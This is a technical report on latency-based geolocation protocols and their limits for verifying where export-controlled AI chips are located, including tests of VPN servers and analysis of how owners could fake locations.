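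Before testing the servers, Weinberg and colleagues compared four methods on the computers of the 190 volunteers and paid workers. They wanted a method whose predicted region always included the true location, even if the region was large. They tested CBG, a simplified Octant, Spotter (which treats each distance as a probability distribution around an average), and a hybrid of Spotter and Octant.

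| Method | Region included the reported location | Region missed by a large distance |
|---|---|---|
| CBG | 90% | about 3% by 5,000 km or more |
| Simplified Octant | about 50% | about 10% by 5,000 km or more |
| Spotter–Octant hybrid | about 50% | about 10% by 5,000 km or more |
| Spotter | less than 50% | about 50% by more than 10,000 km |

All four methods had similar errors when Weinberg and colleagues measured from the centre of the region to the reported location. CBG's regions included more of the reported locations because they were much larger. Such broad estimates suit testing a claimed location. Noise in the participants' measurements also gave CBG an advantage.

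CBG still missed one location in ten, so Weinberg and colleagues modified it to create CBG++. The new version keeps every landmark's calibrated speed at or above 84.5 km per millisecond. It also draws a second disk around each landmark, using the fibre speed limit, and finds the area where the largest number of these disks overlap. It discards any calibrated disk that does not reach this area, then looks for the largest group of remaining calibrated disks that overlap.

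The regions CBG++ predicted included the reported locations of all 190 computers. Weinberg and colleagues had designed the changes to CBG after seeing it fail on the same computers, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on new computers would be. Even zero failures in a new sample of 190 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%.

The tests of the VPN servers give evidence that CBG++ still failed in some cases. Twenty servers shared a company, a network and a block of addresses, so they were almost certainly in one data centre, which Weinberg and colleagues placed in Canada. Yet the 20 regions CBG++ produced for them had no point in common. If the servers were all in one place, at least one region excluded it.

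CBG++ sorted the companies' claims into three groups.

| Verdict | Where the region lay | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Entirely in the claimed country | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | Partly in the claimed country | 642 | 28% |
| False | Entirely outside the claimed country | 638 | 28% |

Timing alone left 995 servers uncertain. Weinberg and colleagues resolved 353 of these with other evidence, such as a list of known data centres. For example, one region covered parts of Chile and Argentina, but its data centres were all in Chile. The figures in the table include these corrections.

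Weinberg and colleagues round both shares up when they say that a third of the servers are definitely outside their advertised countries and another third possibly outside. "Definitely" is also too strong for some of the claims judged false, because CBG++ uses calibrated speeds and its final regions can be too small. Of the 638 servers, 401 appeared to be on a different continent from the one claimed, and the conclusion is most secure for these. An error of 100 km in a disk could change the verdict for a server near a border, but it would rarely place a server on the wrong side of an ocean.

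As one would expect, most false claims were for countries where few companies advertise servers and hosting is harder to obtain. The ten countries with the most advertised servers accounted for 84% of the credible claims but only 11% of the false ones.

Weinberg and colleagues compared their CBG++ verdicts with the results from ICLab's test and five commercial location databases. ICLab's test accepted 23% to 43% of the servers, depending on the company. CBG++ rated 27% to 64% as credible, or 42% to 94% if uncertain cases were counted as credible. MaxMind's database matched at least 82% of each company's claims. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that the companies had influenced the databases, but had no direct evidence.

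These results depend on the servers' operators not trying to defeat the test, and they were not. By delaying traffic to the landmarks, an operator could have enlarged the region until it included the claimed country, changing the verdict from false to uncertain. An operator could also have delayed only the loop back to Frankfurt, which would have made the calculated RTTs too short, or forged early replies from a landmark. Either method could have excluded the server's true location from the region and helped produce a credible verdict for the wrong country.

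A regulator facing dishonest owners would have to prevent both tricks and count uncertain cases as failures, passing only the 44% of servers with credible locations. This rule would reject all 642 uncertain servers, though some were probably where their operators said they were. Nobody knows how many, because the companies declined to comment on the results.

Researchers who use VPN servers still accept this kind of loss. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) tested websites through four VPN services in 14 countries and encountered 221 server addresses. When a database listed a server in its advertised country, the researchers measured the delay to it from a RIPE Atlas device in the same city, within 48 hours of using the server. They chose to exclude doubtful servers rather than risk attributing results to the wrong country.

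## Protocols built for targets that may lie

The operators in the 2018 proxy test made no effort to defeat it. Other researchers have designed protocols for targets that do resist. O'Gara and colleagues discuss three as possible ways to locate AI chips: Client Presence Verification (CPV), VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc.

The designers of these protocols had other uses in mind. CPV is for websites that serve only certain regions. VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc are for networks without a central operator, such as blockchains, whose members want proof that the network's computers are spread around the world. Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues note in a Financial Cryptography 2026 paper that a network concentrated in a few places is vulnerable to natural disasters and hostile laws there.

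### A triangle of landmarks

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) proposed a test of whether a target is inside a triangle with a landmark at each corner. The target forms a further triangle with each pair of landmarks. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the original if the target is inside it, and to more if the target is outside. CPV uses measured delays as the side lengths of all four triangles, counting each millisecond as one kilometre. The scale doesn't matter, because CPV only compares the areas with one another.

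Suppose the delay between each pair of landmarks is 30 ms, which gives the large triangle an area of 390. A target at the centre has a delay of 17.3 ms to each landmark, and the areas of the three smaller triangles also add up to 390. A target outside the triangle, with delays of 30, 30 and 52 ms, gives a total of 1,170. But an honest target at the centre with a slow connection that adds 2.7 ms to each delay would give a total of 595, so CPV has to tolerate some excess.

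CPV measures these delays one way because messages often travel faster in one direction than in the other. Between two landmarks 950 km apart, the median delays were 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. CPV tries to estimate the delay in the faster direction, which reflects distance better. It cannot rely on the target's clock, so each landmark sends the target a signed timestamp, which the target forwards to all three landmarks. The arrival time minus the timestamp is the delay to the target plus the delay from it. CPV keeps the smaller of the two sums for each pair of landmarks and solves for the three separate delays. For example, sums of 7, 8 and 9 ms give delays of 3, 4 and 5 ms.

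A dishonest target can hold back some timestamps, which can make one of the calculated delays shorter. For example, raising the 9 ms sum to 13 ms changes the solution to 1, 6 and 7 ms. But the target cannot reduce any sum, and Abdou and colleagues prove that a point outside the triangle cannot appear inside it unless at least one sum falls.

The proof assumes that delays behave like distances on a flat map, but internet delays often do not. The delay along one side of a triangle can exceed the other two combined, and no triangle can have sides of those lengths. In CPV's evaluation, this happened in about 28% of the triangles calculated for a typical target. CPV counts these cases against the target, repeats the measurement many times and accepts the claim if enough measurements pass. The test needs this tolerance to be usable, but the proof does not cover it.

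### Error rates near the edges

Abdou and colleagues tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 PlanetLab servers in the United States and Canada. They formed 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain, and had every other server claim to be at the centre of each. Targets inside the triangle counted as honest (146) and those outside it as dishonest (2,301). CPV rejected 13% of the honest targets and accepted 7.3% of the dishonest ones (9% according to another passage in the paper).

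The rates fell to 2% and 1% when Abdou and colleagues left out honest targets that were within a tenth of a side's length of any side of the triangle. In an equilateral triangle, the excluded strips cover 57% of the area, so the lower rates apply to less than half of the triangle. Abdou (2018), in *Securing Internet geolocation*, gives these lower rates for CPV and adds that it did slightly worse over Wi-Fi.

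Both pairs of rates are probably optimistic. Abdou and colleagues chose the area tolerance and the pass mark separately for each triangle, knowing which servers were inside. With an average of only four honest targets per triangle, two settings chosen this way can fit the data closely but work less well on new targets. Honest targets also seem to have been hard to confirm, since only 30% of them passed more than half of their measurements. Nine-tenths of the dishonest targets failed every measurement.

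The dishonest servers lied about their location but did not delay any messages, so the evidence that CPV resists added delay comes from the geometric proof. CPV detected false locations more easily when they were farther from the true one, and it rejected 97% of the 1,803 false claims that placed a server more than 200 km from its true location.

A regulator would also have to fit the triangles to a country. CPV shows only that a target is inside a triangle, so a single triangle must lie entirely within the country. Triangles that cross the border can be used together if the area where they all overlap is within the country, but then the target has to pass the test for each of them. A chip near an irregular border might not be in any suitable triangle.

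A relay can also stand in for the target in CPV, because the target only forwards timestamps and signs nothing. An owner could put a machine inside the triangle to forward them. Abdou and colleagues suggest making the target do a computation that would burden such a machine, and Abdou argues that a relay acting for many clients would become slow enough to fail. But the owner of a single data centre could easily afford a dedicated relay. Requiring the chip to sign each timestamp would be a better defence.

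### Nodes that measure one another

*VerLoc*, by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, describes a protocol without trusted landmarks. Every computer in the network, or node, publishes its location and helps check the others' locations. The protocol uses a shared random number to assign each node at least 50 partners, and usually more than 80, so an owner cannot choose friendly ones. The two nodes in each pair send each other 200 messages and publish the smallest RTT they measured.

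VerLoc averages the two RTTs and turns the result into a distance, using a curve fitted to earlier internet measurements. It then guesses the node's position and moves the guess step by step to reduce the mismatch with the measured distances. For a guess whose distance to partner *j* differs from the measured one by Δ*j*, the mismatch is

√( Σ (Δ*j* × *wj*)² / *R* )

where *R* is the number of partners and the weight *wj* allows for the noise expected at that distance. To choose a country, VerLoc overlaps disks drawn at the fibre speed limit and finds the country that best fits the measurements within the overlap.

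VerLoc's main defence against lying is a confidence score, the share of partners for which the RTTs in both directions imply a plausible speed. Suppose a node in Warsaw claims to be in Madrid. It can invent its own measurements and delay its replies to partners in Poland. But it cannot reply sooner to partners in Spain, so the RTTs they measure are much too long for the short distance it claims. VerLoc rejects nodes that score below 0.2. The threshold has to be low because more than half of an honest node's partners typically fail the speed check.

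Kohls and Diaz tested this defence in a simulated European network of 1,000 nodes. Without the score, between a third and half of the false claims made by 50 dishonest nodes succeeded. The next table shows the results with the score.

| Dishonest nodes | False claims accepted | Honest nodes rejected | Honest nodes accepted and placed in the right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 of 950 | 815 (86%) |
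| 200 | 0 | 23 of 800 (3%) | 627 (78%) |
| 300 | 3 | 105 of 700 (15%) | 476 (68%) |
| 350 | 3 | 151 of 650 (23%) | 401 (62%) |

Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc can withstand about 20% dishonest nodes. It fails mainly by misjudging honest nodes, and does so long before it accepts many false locations. The last column matters most to a regulator who wants every chip confirmed in its licensed country. With only 50 dishonest nodes, VerLoc placed 14% of the honest ones in the wrong country.

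The simulated liars were at random locations and claimed random places in other countries. Kohls and Diaz expect a liar to do better by choosing a small country, a place just across a border, or the edge of the network, and they leave such strategies to future work. Spain is at the edge, and in 95% of the failed checks on honest nodes there, the partners were mostly in one direction.

The accuracy figures come from Nym, a live network that hides who is communicating with whom, where thousands of nodes ran a simplified version of VerLoc in 2021. For 943 European nodes, the median location error was 60 km and the mean was 178 km. In the simulation without liars, the median was 103 km. Nobody knew the live nodes' true positions, so Kohls and Diaz measured error from the centre of the city each operator had named. When they compared operators' claims for 1,395 European nodes with MaxMind's database,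 the two disagreed about the country for 9%. Some of the largest errors may therefore come from false or careless claims rather than from VerLoc's estimates.

The simulation also used a stricter setting than the live test. It allowed speeds up to 1% below the normal minimum before counting them as implausible, while the live test allowed 20%. Even so, a third of the live nodes scored below 0.2. Kohls and Diaz did not test how many liars would pass at the looser setting, so the 60 km error cannot be assumed to hold there.

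### Discarding the most restrictive reports

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) returns to CBG's overlapping disks but assumes that some landmarks may lie. The target claims a position, and each landmark exchanges signed messages with it and reports a distance. The user decides in advance what share of dishonest landmarks the protocol should tolerate.

BFT-PoLoc starts at the claimed position and asks how far away the target could really be in each direction. Take a landmark *a* km from the claimed position, with a disk of radius *r*. In a direction at an angle φ to the line leading straight away from the landmark, the disk ends at a distance of

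√(*r*² − *a*² sin² φ) − *a* cos φ

If *a* is 100 km and *r* is 300 km, the target could be up to 200 km from the claimed position, directly away from the landmark, or up to 400 km from it, on the far side of the landmark.

If every landmark is honest, the smallest of these limits is the right one to use. But a dishonest landmark can make its limit arbitrarily small, so BFT-PoLoc discards the smallest limits and uses the next. Suppose two of ten landmarks might be lying, and the limits to the east are 20 km, 60 km, 300 km and seven larger values. BFT-PoLoc discards the first two and uses 300 km. It does the same in every direction and returns the largest result, which Sheng and colleagues call the uncertainty. If all ten landmarks were in fact honest, the limit to the east is 280 km larger than it needed to be.

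Sheng and colleagues prove that the target is never further from its claimed position than the uncertainty, provided the share of dishonest landmarks stays below the chosen level. The proof also assumes that no honest landmark's disk is too small, which depends on calibration. BFT-PoLoc calibrates with a curve that joins the greatest distances seen as the delay rises, and this curve can be tighter than CBG's best line. In the earlier example, joining the five London measurements would turn an RTT of 5 ms into 336 km, while the best line gave 360 km. The target is in Paris, 345 km from London, so the curve would exclude its true location.

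Sheng and colleagues measured how much precision would be lost by using a safer rule. With 450 landmarks, the curve gave 95% of honest American targets an uncertainty below 1,000 km, compared with about 85% for CBG's best line and 67% for the fibre speed limit.

These results come from live measurements of 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States. The devices could not run the protocol's software, so they answered ordinary pings instead of signed messages. More landmarks reduced the uncertainty.

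| Landmarks | Honest targets with uncertainty below 100 km | Below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

Another 206 devices, in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba, claimed to be in the continental United States. All of them had an uncertainty above 1,000 km. Rejecting every target above that limit therefore caught all the false claims, but also rejected 5% to 20% of the honest targets. With 450 landmarks, a limit of 1,500 km rejected only 2% of the honest targets but missed 10% of the false claims. The false claimants did not delay their replies, but delays would only have increased their uncertainty.

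A limit of 1,000 km will not reliably catch false claims that are off by a short distance. A chip just across a border, 100 km from its claimed position, could have an uncertainty of 300 km and pass, unless the regulator also required the whole uncertainty region to lie inside the permitted country.

BFT-PoLoc tolerated few dishonest landmarks in practice. Sheng and colleagues conclude that it withstands 2% dishonest landmarks (nine of the 450) with a 12% error rate in classifying targets. They suggest that it might tolerate up to 10% if the user ignores a 60-degree sector around the direction of greatest uncertainty. Ignoring that sector raised the share of honest targets below 1,000 km by two to six percentage points, but the target could be inside it, so the change gives up the proof's guarantee in the direction where the measurements are weakest. They also claim accuracy above 95% as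 long as most landmarks are honest, but that figure applies only to the calibration step.

### What each protocol assumes

| | CPV | VerLoc | BFT-PoLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Can lie about its location and add delay | Can also report false RTTs | Can lie about its location, add delay or refuse to answer, but cannot forge signatures |
| Landmarks | All three are honest and trust one another | Up to about 20% of nodes can lie | A chosen share can lie, at random locations |
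| Network | Delays between landmarks are a fair guide to the target's delays | Speeds follow a fitted curve, and nobody can block or alter published results | No path to the target is faster than calibration allows |
| Tested on live networks | False claims without added delay | Accuracy with no known attack | False claims without added delay, and the cost of discarding reports |
| Simulated or proved | Resistance to added delay (proof for exact geometry) | Resistance to lying nodes (simulation) | Bound on the target's distance (proof), and calibration with lying landmarks (simulation) |

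*GeoFINDR* (2025) describes a newer protocol for cloud providers that lie about where a customer's virtual machine is running. It selects landmarks whose behaviour resembles the machine's and returns the average of their positions. In the best result with a lying provider, it was accurate to 22.1 km.

### A well-funded owner

The network assumptions are the hardest to guarantee because all three protocols, like CBG, calibrate against ordinary internet traffic, and private fibre can be faster. Suppose CPV's three landmarks are 1,000 km apart and messages between them travel at a quarter of the speed of light. A target at the centre of the triangle should then have a one-way delay of 7.7 ms to each landmark. Over straight private fibre, a chip as far as 670 km outside the triangle could match those delays by adding delay for the nearer landmarks. The proof about added delay does not rule this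 out, because the fast link has already reduced the sums.

A fast link also undermines BFT-PoLoc's guarantee. Discarding a few reports protects against a few bad landmarks, but private fibre could make the disks of many honest landmarks too small at once. Drawing the disks at the fibre speed limit would fix this, but more honest targets would then fail verification, an effect the American test measured.

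VerLoc's limit on dishonest nodes would be hard to enforce if AI chips checked one another's locations. A single company might own more than a fifth of the advanced chips in a country. Random assignment would then pair each of its chips with many others the company owned, and those could report any RTT the company chose.

A regulator could avoid that problem by running its own landmarks, but attackers might still compromise them. O'Gara and colleagues describe attacks that flood landmarks with traffic, alter their clocks or corrupt their calibration, possibly with help from an internet provider. Flooding a landmark mostly causes false rejections. Altering a clock is more dangerous, because the one-sided test clears a chip based on a single short RTT. A hacked landmark in Paris could report an RTT of 1 ms for a chip in Asia, while the owner delayed the chip's answers to every other landmark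 so that all their disks included Paris.

BFT-PoLoc's way of discarding reports suggests a simple defence. If attackers might control up to *k* landmarks, the regulator can require *k* + 1 landmarks to each report an RTT that would clear the chip on its own, so that at least one report comes from a landmark they don't control. Protecting against one hacked landmark therefore requires two landmarks close enough to each data centre, which is easy to arrange in Western Europe but much harder in places where it is difficult to find even one.

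## What the results imply for attested AI chips

An attested accelerator differs from the websites, cloud servers and proxies in the earlier tests in two ways that help the regulator. It can sign a fresh challenge with its own key, which an ordinary server doesn't do when it answers a ping. Its owner also has to register its location in advance, so the regulator can place a landmark nearby and test a single claim. But the owner may have far more money to spend on defeating the test than someone who uses a proxy to watch foreign television.

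### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that something holding the chip's key answered the challenge, but not where it was. The signature is equally valid whether it arrives after 5 ms or 50 ms. Signing prevents the early replies that made the 2017 forgeries so precise, and if the test sets a maximum delay, a late reply only makes the chip fail.

Registration stops the owner from choosing a convenient false location later. The 2024 IAPS report, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, gives the example of an owner in South Africa with chips registered in Canada. If the owner added enough delay to make both countries possible locations, the estimated region would be enormous, and the regulator would notice.

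IAPS also suggests recording each chip's usual delay and investigating sudden changes. An owner can defeat this by delaying every reply by 3 ms from the first day, then removing the extra delay after moving the chip. This can hide up to 300 km of added distance over straight fibre. The maximum delay is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the chip's history.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing tests cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, because a chip can respond only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. They also treat the chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. Timing tests address only the first, so a forbidden customer could still be using a chip that is in the right building.

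### Copied keys

If an owner copies the key, the test's result can be wrong without any sign of error. A company could register a chip in Warsaw, copy its key to a small computer there and ship the chip to a forbidden country. The computer would answer a Warsaw landmark in under a millisecond with a valid signature. The disk calculated from that delay would correctly contain the computer, but not the chip. Adding landmarks or assuming a higher signal speed would not help, because the timing is accurate.

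Tee and Happel note that the security system protecting the key on Nvidia's current chips is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They say focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes could extract keys. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove because it is on the chip itself. Neither source reports that anyone has extracted a key.

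A smuggler wants to keep using the chip, so an attack that destroys it is useless. Each chip also has its own key, so the smuggler has to repeat the work for every chip. AI Frontiers describes a deal in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia over six months. That is roughly $37,500 per chip, so extracting a key would make little sense if it cost more than that. A software flaw that exposed keys would be much more serious, because the owner could use it on every chip at once.

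*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing the chip in an enclosure that erases the key if anyone tampers with it. This defence would require new hardware, and the paper acknowledges several unsolved technical problems.

Tee and Happel instead propose identifying the chip by its physical behaviour. Small manufacturing variations make chips of the same model behave slightly differently. In their test, parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. The landmark sends a number, called a seed, that selects the parts and sets how long each waits. Different seeds give different fingerprints, so the owner cannot answer a new seed with an old recording. Someone has to record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold.

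The test used 24 Nvidia H200 chips and two seeds, with ten runs per chip on each seed. Eight of the ten runs served as the reference record and the other two as checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%. If the single-check rate held in a larger group, checking 1,000 honest chips once each would produce about 12 mismatches.

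A bigger problem is that the owner might be able to speed up the test. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal in fibre can reach the far side of the Earth and return in 0.2 seconds. An owner who made the test run 7% faster could therefore hide a round trip to anywhere in the world. To keep the resulting error in the radius below 100 km, the regulator would need to know the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel warn that overclocking could provide this kind of speedup, but they do not report how much the running time varied.

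Timing the key's reply and checking the fingerprint separately would not solve this. A computer in Warsaw with a copied key could answer the timed challenge, forward the seed to the smuggled chip, and return the chip's fingerprint a fraction of a second later. The fingerprint has to be part of the timed reply, so the fingerprint test must take either much less time or a much more predictable amount of time.

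Recording the fingerprints would also take about 100 minutes of testing per chip before sale. That assumes eight runs for each of 260 seeds, enough for five years of weekly checks if the regulator used each seed only once. Tee and Happel still want to test more chips, see whether fingerprints change with age and temperature, and have attackers try to break the method.

### Measurements on rented GPUs

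*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, combines a fingerprint with live location measurements. They rented GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work, as ordinary customers, without using any manufacturer's key. They compared each machine's claimed site with a list of decoy data-centre locations elsewhere in the world.

| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Radius of smallest disk | Distance from claimed site | Decoys rejected |
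|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia, earlier run | 30 | 3,168 km | not given | 9 of 10 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

For the Sofia run, the paper reports 9 of 11, but its 11 locations include Sofia itself. The measurements could not rule out Reykjavik, so Alpay and Alpay relied on records of who operated the network. They attribute the large disk partly to networks giving pings low priority and partly to indirect routes.

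The B200 result was much better because many landmarks timed the machine and one of them was close, with an RTT of 0.79 ms. The V100's nearest reliable landmark was further away, and the disk around that landmark was nearly four times as wide. This agrees with the earlier accuracy tests, where the distance to the nearest landmark mattered most.

Rejecting all the decoys was fairly easy because they were spread around the world. A disk with a radius of 298 km excludes nearly all of them, but it would often fail to show which side of a border a machine was on.

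The hosts also cooperated. Alpay and Alpay state their guarantee only for cooperative hosts, and note that an owner with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test. They argue that the fingerprint would expose a proxy standing in for the GPU, but in the B200 run the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the host while a separate program measured the fingerprint. A dishonest provider could have put a forwarding machine at the claimed site and the GPU somewhere else. The certificate combines both sets of results, which makes later changes detectable but does not prove that one machine produced them. A chip that signed the timed reply would link the two measurements.

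### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the anti-smuggling test with real delays between data centres. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. IAPS uses one-way times, so at the fibre speed limit the radius is 200 km for each millisecond of delay.

| True location | Distance to Osaka | One-way time | Radius at the fibre speed limit | Radius at the speed of light in a vacuum |
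|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At the fibre speed limit, the Tokyo chip cannot be in China, so it passes. The Shanghai chip could be in Japan, China or many other countries. IAPS would treat this as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

The Tokyo chip passes by a smaller margin than the map suggests. The part of China nearest to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, about 960 km away, so the disk stops about 25 km short of it. If signing added half a millisecond that the landmark could not account for, the disk would grow by 50 km and reach China. IAPS used an average, so using the smallest of many measurements instead would help.

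The disk already includes part of North Korea. IAPS considers a chip there extremely unlikely to respond so fast, because the country's internet connections are poor. That judgement is reasonable for ordinary networks, but it doesn't rest on a physical limit. The disk also just reaches the Russian coast near Nakhodka, about 910 km from Osaka. If the regulator also had to rule out Russia, this honest chip would fail.

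If the Tokyo chip's disk is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, its radius is 1,400 km and it no longer excludes Shanghai. To exploit this, an owner in Shanghai would need an almost perfectly straight radio or laser link to Osaka, since light would take 4.54 of the 4.665 ms to travel that distance. Few owners could build such a link, but a regulator who uses the vacuum speed to avoid judging which links are practical has to fail the Tokyo chip.

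A landmark in Tokyo solves the problem. If the chip answers in 2 ms, including signing time, it must be within 200 km of the landmark at the fibre speed limit, or 300 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. China, North Korea and Russia are all more than 900 km from Tokyo, so the chip passes easily at either speed.

IAPS estimates that a vacuum-speed rule might reject more than half of honest chips, but closer landmarks could greatly reduce that share. With too few landmarks, the results would be hard to act on. If half of 980 honest sites failed along with 20 dishonest ones, only about 4% of the failures would involve smuggling.

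IAPS expects a few dozen landmarks to be enough worldwide. It would place several on each continent far from restricted countries, and one in each major city or subregion in East Asia and Eastern Europe. It estimates the total cost at under $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million for the chips' software. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the $300 million worth of chips in that one smuggling deal.

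### Three classes of owner

IAPS divides owners into three classes by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. The table's last column applies the timing evidence to each class.

| Class | Behaviour | Examples from IAPS | Likely response to a signed test with a maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery | US technology companies | Comply |
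| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but wants to stay hidden | Shell companies, or large companies with suspicious government ties | Copy keys, attack a landmark or use sites close to a border |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and doesn't mind discovery | Hostile states and their intelligence agencies | Any of these, or simply stop answering |

For covert owners, IAPS relied on the 74% figure from the 2010 study by Gill and colleagues. IAPS took it to be the chance of moving a chip's apparent location by up to 1,000 km undetected, and concluded that an owner could reliably deceive only if the chip was within several hundred kilometres of its claimed location. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because it measures only how often the estimated region stayed below a size limit.

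The mistake matters less for the anti-smuggling test. The 74% figure comes from attempts to move an estimated location by adding delay. The anti-smuggling test instead sets a maximum delay and fails any chip whose responses all exceed it, regardless of the estimated location. An owner near a border still has an advantage, but it comes from the maximum delay, which is so short there that the regulator may have to relax it.

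IAPS argues that even an imperfect test would deter many owners. It compares the test to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it. Covert owners would have to maintain the deception constantly, and one error could expose them. Open adversaries would face higher costs and occasional discovery.

This argument is strongest when each chip's location must be faked separately. If each of 1,000 smuggled chips had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a round of tests, at least one would almost certainly be exposed. But chips in one building share a connection, so a fast link that hides the location of one will probably hide the location of all of them. The chance that any chip is exposed may then be closer to 1%.

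Deterrence also requires a penalty. The loss of future supply could deter a large cloud company, but not a shell company that can disappear after one sale. If the shell company's chips stop responding to location checks, the regulator learns that something is wrong, but the chips keep running in the forbidden country.

One response, which IAPS considers an option for later, is to make chips slow down or stop when they cannot confirm their location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that remote shutdown could create new security weaknesses. An outsider might gain control of it, or the body in charge might misuse it. Burga thinks simple location checks are more feasible in the near term.

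A chip that restricts itself also has to verify that its landmarks are real. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip technology company, told Semiconductor Engineering that an owner could put a chip in a private data centre and imitate the servers the chip uses to find its location. The chip would then calculate that it was a few milliseconds from a trusted server. Best's solution is for the servers to prove their identity too. The regulator avoids this problem when its own landmarks measure the delays, since it can ignore any location the chip calculates.

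### Far from a border and near one

The test's usefulness depends mostly on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden place. The examples below assume a landmark in the centre of each city and use the longest RTT that would still exclude the forbidden country.

| Landmark and forbidden country | Distance to that country | Maximum RTT at the fibre speed limit | Maximum RTT at the vacuum speed |
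|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, with China forbidden | about 1,970 km (Hainan Island) | 19.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Seoul, with China forbidden | about 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Gdansk, with Russia forbidden | about 65 km | 0.65 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Singapore, with Malaysia forbidden | about 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |

An honest chip in Singapore should easily be able to show that it is not in China. If it answers a landmark in 3 ms, including signing, it is within 450 km of that landmark, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The landmark could be as far away as Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. The round trip would take about 8 ms at a quarter of the speed of light, the median ping speed in the 2015 study, and any time under about 12.5 ms would rule out China.

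The owner has few ways to cheat from China. Private fibre and radio links are still too slow, and delaying the reply makes the chip fail the location check. The owner would have to copy the key or attack the landmark. This is the strongest case for using delay to locate AI chips, and it meets a practical need, because Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia among the places at high risk of diverting chips.

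It would be hard to prove from delays that the same chip had not crossed into Malaysia, so a regulator enforcing a licence for Singapore alone would need another method. If the concern is that chips will move through Malaysia to China, repeated tests could still reveal the move to China, because a chip there would no longer pass.

Gdansk is harder because the nearest Russian territory, on the Vistula Spit, is closer than the 100 km margin that IAPS gives. The maximum RTT at the fibre speed limit is therefore about 0.65 ms. The best RTT to the B200 was 0.79 ms even without signing, so it would fail.

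If the regulator raised the maximum to 2 ms to help honest owners, a chip in the city of Kaliningrad, roughly 125 km from Gdansk, could pass. A round trip over a straight fibre link would take 1.25 ms, leaving 0.75 ms for signing and detours. IAPS estimates that leasing fibre between the two cities would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even at the higher price, a year's lease would cost only about as much as 37 chips at the prices in the $300 million deal, which would not stop someone moving thousands of chips.

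Putting a landmark inside the Gdansk data centre would shorten the honest chip's RTT, but the owner controls the building and could move the landmark along with the chips. The regulator could time the landmark from elsewhere, but would face the same border problem. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described a related system in which neighbouring machines ping each other. The pings can show that one machine has left the group, but not where the group is.

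To help locate chips near restricted countries, O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite signals that receivers can authenticate, or landmarks connected by satellite. The owner would probably have to install antennas, and some designs would need a secure clock near the chip so that nobody could replay old signals.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a physical check, which would ask owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would make using copied keys riskier, because the owner would have to produce the real chip. But two days may be enough to bring a chip back from just across a border, so the check would show that the owner has the chip more clearly than it would show where the chip had been kept.

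### Arguments for and against using it on chips

Avellar and Grunewald give the most recent detailed case for delay-based checks. They rate both these checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, but consider the checks much less invasive. They accept that owners could add delay, use private fibre or attack landmarks, but argue that the method is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. They would use it as a first check and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

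The evidence supports this use better than it supports the high rating. A fast signed reply is good evidence that a chip is outside a distant forbidden country. But if a site is near a border or far from any landmark, many honest chips could fail the test, and inspectors would still have to visit.

Supporters also tend to apply results from one kind of test to another. AI Frontiers suggests that slow replies would produce a large region, which regulators could treat as a sign of tampering. In the 2010 and 2017 tests, region size was a poor sign of tampering when the move was short or when owners could shorten delays. Slow replies are more useful as a reason to withhold approval than as evidence that the owner cheated.

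The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed US chip tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations have also asked for proof that chip tracking works at a global scale before it becomes mandatory. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the requirements, replies that no one can provide this proof if the same groups oppose deployment, and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

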